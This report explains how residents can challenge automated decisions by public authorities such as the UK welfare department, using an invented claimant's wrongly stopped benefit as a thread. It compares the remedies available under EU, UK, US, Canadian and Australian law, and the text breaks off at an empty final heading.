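# Contesting automated decisions by public authorities: the remedies owed and the effect of performance targets

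## How an automated public decision is made, challenged and corrected

Public authorities use software to fine drivers, recalculate taxes, stop benefits and record debts against people. An automated decision is one that software makes about a person, or that an official makes while relying mainly on the software's output. In this report, a resident is anyone subject to a public authority's decision, whatever their nationality. When a decision is wrong, the resident can normally ask the authority to change it and, if the authority refuses, go to a court or tribunal. Whether the error is then corrected depends partly on the law and partly on how the authority measures its own work.

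The most obvious reason to automate is volume. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British welfare department, pays benefits to about 24.3 million people, according to its *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026). DWP could not afford enough officials to check that many claims against pay records every month. Software can do it cheaply, and it applies the same rule to every file, which makes decisions fairer as long as the rule is right.

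Authorities also lose money to fraud and mistakes. In the financial year 2025-26 the Department for Work and Pensions overpaid £9.9 billion, or 3.2% of its benefit spending. Fraud accounted for 2.2 percentage points of that, claimants' mistakes for 0.6 and the department's own mistakes for 0.4. It also underpaid people by £1.2 billion. Sir Peter Schofield, the department's most senior civil servant, gave MPs these figures in a letter in May 2026, which Beyond the Vote, a digest of parliamentary papers, summarises in *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

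### Six steps, from the data to the remedy

Ruth Dobbs, an invented resident, works part-time in a school kitchen. She receives a benefit that falls as her earnings rise, and one month it stops.

Her case begins with a data error. A payroll clerk at a firm where Ruth has never worked mistypes one digit of an employee's national insurance number, which identifies people to the tax and benefit offices, and the tax record now shows Ruth with a second job. The welfare department has not yet done anything. Ruth cannot see the record, and to an official it looks like any other. Real errors of this kind can affect many people. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* reports that the British tax office wrongly stripped about 23,000 families of child benefit because data falsely showed they had emigrated.

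A program at the welfare department then compares the earnings Ruth declared with the earnings in the tax record, finds a gap, and flags her claim by putting it on a list. A flag is only a signal that a case may break the rules, before anyone has decided anything. The program may miss a claim that is wrong, or it may flag one that is right. If Ruth's claim is right, she is a false positive, a person whom the authority wrongly identifies as breaking the rules or as ineligible. Flags can also go unread. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising evidence to MPs about the department's accounts, records that earlier funding had covered the processing of only half the alerts that came from tax data. While an alert goes unopened, any overpayment keeps growing, and so does the debt the claimant will eventually face.

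A case officer makes the decision. The officer asks Ruth, through her online account, for payslips from the second job. She has none to send because the job does not exist, and it is hard to prove that someone has never worked somewhere. When the deadline passes, the officer stops her benefit and calculates a debt of £1,900 for the months in which she supposedly held both jobs. Such errors usually result from some mixture of a short deadline, a heavy caseload and automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. An authority may also suspend payment before it has decided anything. Jamie Thunder of the charity Z2K told Big Issue that a suspension by the department's review team can last for months.

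Ruth learns of the decision from a notice, which in most authorities is a template filled in by software. It should tell her what the authority has decided, why, and how and by when she can challenge it. If the only reason given is "a change in your circumstances", she has nothing to correct, whereas if the notice names the employer and the months, she can quickly see the mistake. Countries differ in how much of this the law requires an authority to tell her.

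Ruth's challenge starts with an objection, a request that the authority change its decision. The authority or its contractor then reconsiders the decision in an internal review. If the reviewer checks only the same tax record, the answer will be the same. Ruth can then appeal to a court or tribunal independent of the authority, but many people give up before that point. The authority may keep collecting the debt in the meantime unless the challenge has suspensive effect, which bars the authority from enforcing the decision while the challenge is pending.

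If she wins, the authority restores her benefit, cancels the debt and pays what it withheld. This is an individual remedy, which corrects the decision about one person and includes repayment or compensation where the authority owes it. But the wrong digit remains in the tax record, so the program may flag her again next month. The remedy also does nothing for other residents affected by the same fault. They need a systemic remedy, which corrects the cause of an error and every decision it affected, including those nobody challenged.

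A systemic remedy takes far more work. In 2015 the department issued flawed guidance on how to average the earnings of people who receive Carer's Allowance, a benefit for those who look after a disabled person. Over ten years it wrongly recorded about 26,000 carers as overpaid and pursued some of them for debt, according to Credit Connect's *DWP faces scrutiny over bank account check powers*. To find them, officials must review 200,000 cases, nearly eight for each carer wronged, over roughly two years, with £75 million set aside for redress, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of an inquiry by MPs. Smaller batches of cases are easier to correct. The department has rescinded almost 200 civil penalties issued between 2023 and 2025, citing procedural errors and insufficient evidence, according to Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties*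 (2026).

Officials sometimes admit individual errors more readily than systemic ones. *Reforming Benefits Decision Making* (2024), by the law reform charity JUSTICE and the administrative justice council AJC, reports that the department accepted that individual errors should not have happened. It adds that systemic, repeated errors continue to cause hardship.

### Who decides: the software or the official

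Software flagged Ruth, and a person then stopped her benefit. Authorities also divide the work between software and people in other ways, and the division determines where an error can still be caught.

In some systems the software decides alone. Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age on low incomes, depends on monthly earnings, which the Department for Work and Pensions collects automatically from the tax office's real-time records. Claimants get the right amount without filling in a form if the earnings data are right, but any error goes straight into the payment, and the claimant is likely to be the first person to see it. *You reap what you code* (2023), by the charity Child Poverty Action Group, examines how claimants dispute awards that have changed in this way. Software flags can also take effect automatically. Big Issue reported that the department automatically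 suspended some flagged claims until early 2024, when it dropped the practice, while insisting that a member of staff had always made the final decision on fraud or error. A claimant with no other income might still have had to wait for that decision without any money.

In a second arrangement, software produces a result and an official approves it. The department handles claims to Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose illness limits their work, partly in this way. Software matches the medical conditions in a claim and registers it, then an agent reviews the case and decides whether to award the benefit. GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions* reports the department's figures of more than 780,000 cases since July 2020 and 42,500 working hours saved, or a little over three minutes a case. The tool's predictions are correct 87% of the time, so the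 agent is there to catch the other 13%. The department stresses that agents do not simply accept the result, but it would help to know how often they overrule it.

The same gap affects the department's model for advances, the early payments that support a claimant until the first Universal Credit payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official description, describes it as a machine-learning classifier that assesses the risk of each request before any money is paid. DWP told MPs in December 2025 that over three years agents had reviewed and rejected around 7,000 requests that the model flagged as high-risk, directly saving under £5 million. That figure covers only the cases where the agent agreed with the model. Judging the model also requires the number of flagged requests that agents cleared, which are its false positives. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC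 anti-fraud algorithm?* reports some evidence on false positives from the department's own assessment of its Universal Credit anti-fraud algorithm. The algorithm was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over, although referrals in that group were less likely to prove correct when a human reviewed them.

Finally, some software only selects cases for officials to investigate. In November 2026 the department was testing this on live Universal Credit claims. A model helps to pick claims for a Targeted Case Review, and staff make every decision after that, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* (2026). Researchers have warned that the selection could disadvantage some claimants. A Targeted Case Review checks whether a claimant is getting too much or too little, as Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains.

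A few weeks earlier, on 22 October, the department had told MPs that it does not use artificial intelligence to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", in a written answer published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The two statements are compatible, since a review of accuracy is not a fraud investigation. But according to CPAG's *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*, the department recovers any overpayment that a review finds and, where it thinks fit, pursues a penalty or prosecution.

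Authorities tend to defend this third arrangement by saying that the software does not make decisions. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, said this about a tool that sorted visa applicants into three levels of risk between 2015 and 2020, partly by nationality. The risk level determined how closely officials examined each application. According to *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024), two campaigning organisations challenged the tool in court. The ministry replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", then withdrew it before a judge could hear the case. Palmiotto argues more broadly that most public systems assist officials without replacing them, while European data protection law is built around decisions with no human involvement.

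The defence is partly sound, because an official who does not know why a case was selected can judge it on its merits, and authorities can arrange for this. Foxglove, one of the two organisations that had challenged the visa tool, later obtained details of an earlier risk score at the welfare department. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that caseworkers did not see the score and received a random mixture of high-risk and low-risk cases, and concludes that the algorithm did not influence the outcome of their reviews. Coming from a critic, this is decent evidence that selection and decision can be kept separate.

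Even so, the way claims are selected for review can make one group look more error-prone than another. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 claimants, and one claim in ten contains a mistake. A model sends 2,000 claims from the first group to review and 500 from the second, choosing no better than chance within each group. Officials who judge every file perfectly will find 200 mistakes in the first group and 50 in the second, so the first will appear to have four times as many. In the first group, 1,800 people with correct claims will also have had to go through a review, compared with 450 in the second.

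Reviews can also be hard on claimants. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes the case of a 64-year-old woman in Bristol, whom it calls Jane. Her reviews began in August 2024, well before the November test, and the department knew that she had a history of suicidal thoughts. The first review ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. A second began less than three months later, although the department should leave at least six months between reviews, and a third followed in November 2026. The Independent Case Examiner, which handles complaints the department has failed to resolve, upheld two complaints from her, with payments of £250 and £100. The department did not tell her that the reviews would stop until the day of the second finding. Hers is a single, extreme case, and there is little research on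 how claimants generally fare. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) is the first empirical study of the reviews, and it is based on 22 interviews.

### Why authorities have targets, and what an error costs them

A performance target is a figure by which others judge an authority, its staff or its contractor, such as savings, speed or the number of fines. A welfare department could hardly do without targets, even if they explain part of what happened to Ruth. It cannot observe the total of wrong payments directly, because it would already have corrected any claims it knew were wrong. Officials therefore estimate the rate of wrong payments from a sample of claims. In 2025-26 the benefits they sampled made up 91% of benefit spending, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026). The audit office has qualified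 its opinion on the department's accounts for 37 years running because of fraud and error, according to its report *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). Without a published rate and a date for reducing it, Parliament could not tell whether the next year was any better.

Targets also justify budgets. Schofield told MPs that the department initially expected Targeted Case Reviews to return £7 for every £1 spent. The department has promised £14.6 billion of gross savings from work on fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030-31, and it expects overpayments to fall to 2.8% of spending by 2028-29. MPs asked for a more ambitious figure, but the department refused (Civil Service World, *DWP rejects call for ‘more ambitious’ fraud and error reduction target*).

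Case reviews save money by finding past errors and preventing future overpayments, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025). An authority that counts savings this way can enter Ruth's case twice, once for the £1,900 debt and once for the benefit it no longer pays her. If she wins, the authority should remove both entries.

Correcting an error takes staff time and reduces the savings or revenue an authority has recorded, while an error nobody challenges often costs the authority nothing. The share of adverse decisions that are wrong, called the false discovery rate, can therefore stay high without making any figure in the authority's accounts worse.

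Officials' mistakes account for much of what needs correcting. In 2024-25, errors by the department or other parts of government caused £1 billion of overpayments and £1.2 billion of underpayments, Civil Service World reported, so residents lost more than they gained. The department has accepted a recommendation from MPs to do more about such errors. Yet when an official's mistake leads to an overpayment of Universal Credit, the department can reclaim the money as if the mistake were the claimant's. In November 2026 an MP asked how many people had requested a waiver of such a debt and how many had received one. The department replied that it no longer tracks these overpayments separately (UK Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2026).

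## The legal rights to an explanation, a human review and a challenge

Ruth Dobbs can challenge the decision to stop her benefit because a public authority made it, and she could do so even if a clerk had worked everything out by hand. She may have further rights because software was involved, depending on where she lives and, in most places, on how much the case officer really did. An authority may avoid rights that depend on the officer's role by putting an official at the end of the process.

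### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed how public authorities and companies use personal data in the European Union since May 2018. Police and prosecutors come under a separate directive. The GDPR deals with automated decisions in the four paragraphs of Article 22.

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A fine, a tax debt or the end of a benefit plainly has legal effects, so disputes with public authorities tend to be about whether the decision was "solely" automated. A decision still counts as solely automated if an official merely clicks "approve". Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by the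 Austrian social affairs ministry, explain that the official needs both the training and the power to depart from what the software proposes. They add that, on a widespread view, Article 22 no longer applied once the process ensured that a person checked each case, and that person's automation bias had no legal consequence.

Paragraph 2 allows fully automated decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. Public authorities rely mostly on authorisation by law, because decisions such as parking fines do not arise from a contract.

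For decisions based on contract or consent, paragraph 3 obliges the organisation to offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to give their view and a way to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, paragraph 2 requires that law to lay down "suitable measures" to protect the person but does not list them. Read on its own, the article therefore gives an explicit right to contest a bank's automatic refusal of a loan but not an automated tax assessment.

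Countries have filled this gap in different ways. The Dutch act that implements the GDPR lifts the ban where an automated decision does not rest on profiling (the use of personal data to predict or evaluate something about a person) and is necessary to meet a legal duty or carry out a public task. For companies, the act treats the three rights in paragraph 3 as sufficient protection. It does not list these rights for public bodies, so the main safeguard against their decisions is the ordinary right to object and then go to court. German administrative law allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion. This rule suits a tax calculation much better than a judgment about whether someone tried hard enough to find work.

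Under paragraph 4, an automated decision may be based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest set out in law. Suitable safeguards must be in place in either case.

### How the Court of Justice has read the GDPR

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the word "solely" in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the agency would not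 owe the applicant an explanation, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

Public authorities make SCHUFA's argument too, as the Home Office did over its visa tool. After *SCHUFA*, an authority in the EU needs to show what its officials do with a score. The score may count as the decision if officials stop the benefit in nearly every case the software flags, however many people handled the file, but it probably does not if they clear a large share of those cases. The rate at which officials overrule the software is therefore legal evidence. The authority holds that evidence, and under the GDPR the authority is also responsible for demonstrating that it complies. It is less clear how far the ruling covers a flag that only opens an investigation, because someone would have to show that the investigation itself has a sufficiently serious effect.

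The judgment also narrowed the gap in paragraph 3. The Court drew on a recital, an explanatory passage that precedes the articles, to describe what a law authorising automated decisions must contain. The required measures include sound statistical methods, steps to minimise the risk of errors and correct them, and at least the three rights that paragraph 3 gives in cases of contract or consent. A resident facing an automated tax assessment can therefore argue that the law behind it must offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. The resident still has to find those rights in national procedure, where their form may long predate the software.

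The right to an explanation comes mainly from Article 15, the right of access, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, along with its significance and likely consequences. The Court interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, after a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found her insufficiently creditworthy. It held that the organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the outcome might meet that duty, but handing over an algorithm or a complex formula does not. For Ruth, it would be enough to say that her benefit would have continued if the tax record had not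 shown a second employer.

The Court also held that an organisation that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A public authority therefore cannot refuse an explanation solely because the contractor that supplied its software claims confidentiality.

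Member states may restrict the right of access by law to protect important public interests, including taxation and social security, so a fraud model may be harder to examine than a credit score. An organisation has a month to answer an access request and can extend that by two more. A Dutch resident normally has six weeks to object, so an authority could meet the GDPR deadline but answer too late to help with the objection, unless the resident objects first and adds the grounds afterwards.

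The GDPR's rules on correction are strongest for the data itself. Authorities must take every reasonable step to rectify inaccurate personal data, whether or not anyone has asked. An authority that corrects a record must also tell the bodies to which it passed the error, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In Ruth's case, the tax office would have to tell the welfare department about the wrong digit. A person who has suffered damage from a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation. But correcting a record does not by itself reopen the decisions based on it, because administrative law governs whether they can be reopened.

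### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. Its draft replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of situations in which organisations may make them. It also let an automated decision count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it.

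The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted the redesign. By March 2026 an early Council draft appeared to have dropped it, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, the European network of digital rights groups, which welcomed the change. The Council's explanatory note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the compromise text kept the prohibition, its limited exceptions and the rights-based wording. The text still included a recital with the Commission's looser reading of "necessary" for contracts.

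The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the governments had settled their negotiating position on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks on a final text can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Article 22 therefore still has its original wording in early December 2026. Even if the Council's position became law, people disputing fines and benefits would notice little difference, because the clarification concerns contracts. The Commission's redesign carried a greater risk for them, since lawyers could have argued that *SCHUFA*, which treats paragraph 1 as a prohibition, no longer described the law.

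### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates artificial intelligence as a product, with duties for the companies that build systems (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers). Wendehorst and Dorffner describe Article 86, which Parliament added late in the negotiations, as the only individual right in the strict sense that the Act gives affected people.

The right arises when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than a safety component of critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Article 86*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the deployer to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the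 main elements of the decision. The right does not apply where EU or national law makes an exception, or where other EU law already provides the same right.

Article 86 is broader than Article 22 because it applies even when an official takes the decision. A recital narrows the right to decisions that rest mainly on the system's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner would include any use of the output that is capable of substantially influencing the result, though they accept that *SCHUFA* removed much of the need for a separate right. Article 86 also provides much less than Article 22, since the resident gets an explanation but no review of the case and no correction.

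Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, and whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Ordinary parking fines do not fit any of its categories, and a recital excludes administrative tax proceedings from the law enforcement category. The software must also be an AI system, meaning it infers from its inputs how to produce an output. A program that only subtracts one earnings figure from another, as Ruth's did, probably does not qualify, although some very harmful public systems have been simple arithmetic.

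An Annex III system also falls outside the high-risk category if its provider judges that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*). Kowalski, a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines the presence of a human makes no difference to whether a system is high-risk. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a model that scores claimants for fraud risk should still count as high-risk. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that a deployer cannot avoid Article 86 by saying that it used a high-risk system only for preparatory work.

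### Does Article 86 already apply?

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect and postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment neither changes its wording nor gives it a new date. The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, so on the plain text, Article 86 has applied since then.

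An authority that wanted to refuse an explanation would still have two arguments. One is that Article 86 depends on the term "high-risk", which is defined by the classification rules in Section 1 of Chapter III. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists those rules among the postponed parts. It could follow that no Annex III system is legally high-risk before December 2027. This is arguable but not very convincing, because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and legislators who were postponing other provisions could easily have postponed Article 86 too.

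The authority's better argument rests on Article 111(2). As amended, it applies "this Regulation" to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the Chapter III date only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date onwards. The wording covers the whole Act, not just the postponed chapter, except for the bans on certain practices. Every benefits model now in use entered service before 2 December 2027. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030. Read literally, Article 111(2) would let a welfare office decline to explain an unchanged model's role for almost four more years.

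A court might read the exemption in Article 111(2) more narrowly. The recital on that article covers new requirements and certification for products already on the market, and an authority can explain a decision without redesigning anything. The narrower reading seems more sensible, but the literal one is strong, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on it. For now, a resident can cite Article 86 as law in force, but will probably meet resistance if the system is old. Critics attacked the exemption while the amendment was being negotiated, as Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* reported.

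The deployer's duty to tell people that it is using a high-risk system on them is in Section 3 of Chapter III, so it does not start until December 2027. Until then, residents may have a right to ask about a system that no one has to tell them is being used. They can complain to the authority that supervises AI products in their country, although Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt that such a complaint should be called a remedy. FPF found that only a limited number of member states had notified their contact points for these authorities.

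### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026.

Article 22A defines which decisions the rules cover. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there was "no meaningful human involvement", and it is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Whoever assesses whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22B keeps a general ban on such decisions when they use sensitive data, with exceptions similar to the European ones. It also bars fully automated decisions that rely on a new legal basis called recognised legitimate interests. Other automated decisions no longer need to fit one of three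 exceptions. The organisation still needs a lawful basis for using the data, but it may automate the decision if it provides the safeguards.

Article 22C lists those safeguards. The organisation must give people information about the decisions it has taken and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This improves on the European text in one respect, because the same list applies to decisions authorised by law. A British benefit claimant therefore does not have to infer the right to contest from a recital and a judgment about a credit agency. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulations, without a new act of Parliament, what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

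The regime depends on that boundary. The department would say that a human decided to stop Ruth's benefit. Ruth could answer that the officer never considered whether the second job existed and only acted on the data match. British courts may consider *SCHUFA* but need not follow it, and they have not settled how much thought makes human involvement meaningful.

Ruth's most useful rights do not depend on the answer. Under benefits law she can ask for written reasons if the notice lacks them, request an internal review known as mandatory reconsideration, and then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which can replace the department's decision with its own. Data protection law is more useful for fixing the source of the problem, because it gives her a right to have the tax record corrected.

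### The United States

In American constitutional law, protection depends first on what the person stands to lose. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid the federal government and the states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without "due process of law". In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this guarantee to welfare benefits to which a person is legally entitled.

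New York had given recipients seven days' notice and a chance to object in writing before it stopped their payments, but a full hearing only afterwards. The Court found this insufficient by five votes to three. An eligible person could be left with nothing to live on while waiting for the hearing, which would make it harder to fight the case. The state had to hold a hearing before it stopped the money. It had to give timely notice with detailed reasons, and let recipients speak in person, confront adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer if they could find one. An impartial decision-maker who had not taken part in the original decision had to decide the case on the evidence presented and give reasons.

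*Goldberg* gives Ruth more protection than Articles 22 and 86 combined. Her payments would continue until the hearing, which amounts to suspensive effect, and she could tell someone in person that she has never worked for the firm in question. These protections apply whether software, an official or both made the decision. But the full protections apply only to benefits that people need to survive. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court adopted a more flexible test that also weighs the cost of extra procedure, and a driver with a parking fine can expect far less than a hearing in advance.

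Due process can apply to the software itself when people have no other way to contest the result. In Idaho, adults with developmental disabilities sued after the state's Medicaid programme used a formula to cut their care budgets. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal appeals court in 2015 upheld an order against the state because its notices did not adequately explain the reductions. In 2016, after years of litigation, the trial court ruled that the budget tool was so unreliable that it violated due process.

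Remedies for past losses are weak. In *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), the Supreme Court held that federal courts generally cannot order a state to pay welfare benefits it wrongly withheld in the past, because states are immune from such claims. A federal judge can order the state to follow the rules in future, but people usually have to seek back payments through the state's own hearings and courts.

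Federal agencies also have instructions specific to AI in Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights or access to critical government services. Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place, including testing before use, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring and human oversight. Where appropriate, they must give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

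The memorandum applies widely, because AI can be the principal basis for a decision even when an official signs it. But it is an instruction from one part of government to another, so a resident cannot sue an agency simply for ignoring it. It also does not bind the states that run most welfare programmes or the cities that issue parking fines. It drops the previous memorandum's requirement that agencies notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them.

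### Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to most federal departments since 2019. It covers technology that assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker, so a department cannot avoid the directive by keeping an official in the process. Of the rules described here, it most closely matches how authorities use software.

Before launching a system, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels according to its likely effect on people's rights, health, economic interests and the environment. The department's duties increase with the level. Software may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The department must give notice that it is using automation and provide a meaningful explanation. For the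 more serious refusals, the explanation must come with the decision. A meaningful explanation covers the system's role, the data and criteria it used, and the main factors behind the outcome.

The directive requires departments to tell people about any existing ways to challenge a decision. It creates no new tribunal and no right to a fresh decision. Someone whose benefit claim fails uses the ordinary appeal for that benefit or asks the Federal Court to review the decision's legality. Departments must monitor results for unintended effects, which may reveal a widespread error, but the directive does not require them to reopen past decisions. It also does not apply to the provinces, which run social assistance.

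The classification deserves some scepticism because the department that wants the system also fills in the questionnaire, and a lower level means fewer duties. Publishing the assessments lets outsiders object, provided they know enough about the system to spot a wrong answer.

### Australia after Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful welfare debts by averaging people's annual income. A royal commission into the scheme reported in July 2023 and recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. It said people should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain in plain language on their websites how automation works, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems. The government began consulting on a framework in November 2024.

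A narrower reform takes effect on 10 December 2026, when the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 will require organisations, including federal agencies, to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty covers decisions that could significantly affect a person's rights or interests, if a computer program uses personal information to make them or to do something substantially and directly related to making them. The policy must state the kinds of information and decisions involved. The duty therefore extends to software that only assists an official, but it requires only a general description, from which Ruth could not learn why her payment had stopped.

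In Australia, she could seek a correction through the ordinary route of an internal review and then an appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can decide the case afresh. Social security law treats a decision made by an authorised computer program as the responsible official's own, so those rights apply to it. In other areas of law, an automated outcome may not count as a decision at all. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to settle his debt and waive the interest. Two of three federal judges held that the tax office had not decided to waive it, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding, so the taxpayer lost the benefit of the letter. The dissenting judge objected that the law should keep up with how authorities now make decisions. That seems right, because if a decision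 requires human thought, the most automated outcomes are the hardest to rely on or review.

### The rights compared

| Rule | Trigger | Explanation | Human review | Independent appeal | Duty to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 and related rights | A solely automated decision with legal or similar effects, including a score on which the decision-maker draws strongly | Meaningful information about the logic, on request; national law may restrict it | Yes for contract and consent; for decisions authorised by law, through the measures *SCHUFA* requires | Data protection authority and courts; national administrative courts for the decision itself | Correct inaccurate data and tell recipients; compensation for damage from a breach |
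| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of an Annex III high-risk system; application to existing systems disputed | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None | None of its own; complaint to the supervisor of AI products | None |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision; reasons also available under benefits law | Yes, on request | First-tier Tribunal for benefits, under separate law | Correct inaccurate data; the tribunal can replace a benefit decision |
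| US: *Goldberg v. Kelly* | The state stops a subsistence benefit to which a person is entitled, with or without software | Detailed reasons in advance | A hearing before payment stops | Courts; the initial hearing officer may work for the agency | Payment continues until the hearing; federal courts generally cannot order states to make back payments |
| US: M-25-21 | A federal agency uses AI as a principal basis for a high-impact decision | No individual duty | Yes, where appropriate | A chance to appeal, which may be within the agency | Agencies must address failures in the system; no individual right to compensation |
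| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A federal system assists or replaces an official's judgment | Yes, in more detail at higher impact levels | A human makes the final decision at Levels III and IV | Existing appeals and the Federal Court | Monitor for unintended results; no duty to reopen past decisions |
| Australia: privacy reform and existing review law | For disclosure, a program makes or substantially assists a significant decision; for review, an official decision | General description in a privacy policy from 10 December 2026; individual reasons under other laws | Internal review of benefit decisions | Administrative Review Tribunal for benefits | The tribunal can replace a benefit decision; compensation for poor administration is largely discretionary |

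## What a resident needs in order to object

Most laws on automated decisions give Ruth Dobbs some right to an explanation. But an explanation doesn't correct the decision, and even a good one may leave her unable to show that the welfare department is wrong. To object with a fair chance of success, she has to know that the department made a decision, how it made it, and why. The law mostly deals with what she has to know, but she also needs evidence that answers the department's reasons and enough help and time to put a case together.

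### How a challenge fails

People cannot object to a decision they have never heard of. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman near Boston who had been following up on her application for housing help for about ten years. On one visit she found that the housing authority had removed her name from the list, and staff told her only to reapply. The authority sent its letters by certified mail, but one of its managers wondered whether people received its warnings. Drivers fined in the Netherlands also have problems with missing information.

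Ruth also needs to know how the department reached its decision. If she thinks an officer doubted the payslips from her school, she will send them again, but they contain no information about a second job. Fraud-detection systems make such misunderstandings likely. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, describes these systems as opaque and largely unaccountable to the people accused.

To object to a decision, a resident needs the reasons for it as well as the figures, as the Idaho case over care budgets for disabled adults shows. The state's software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer on an assessment form. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). The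 state's notices included the calculation, but the court found that people still could not easily tell why their budgets had fallen. They could not tell whether their needs, the assessor's answers or the amounts in the software had changed since the previous year.

Suppose the department does tell Ruth its reason, which is that she failed to declare a second job. She knows this is false, but an officer with a tax record on the screen may not take her word for it. She needs to see the record so that she can write to the firm it names and ask the payroll clerk to check the national insurance number. Otherwise, she can only repeat that she has never worked anywhere else.

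A resident needs time to do all this. In Britain she normally has one month to request a mandatory reconsideration, and the firm may take most of that month to reply. The housing authority near Boston generally gave residents 10 days to answer its letters. Challenging the software itself takes far longer. The court in Idaho called the case there "immensely complex" and awarded the residents' lawyers $400,234.26 for four years of work.

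### What to add to an explanation

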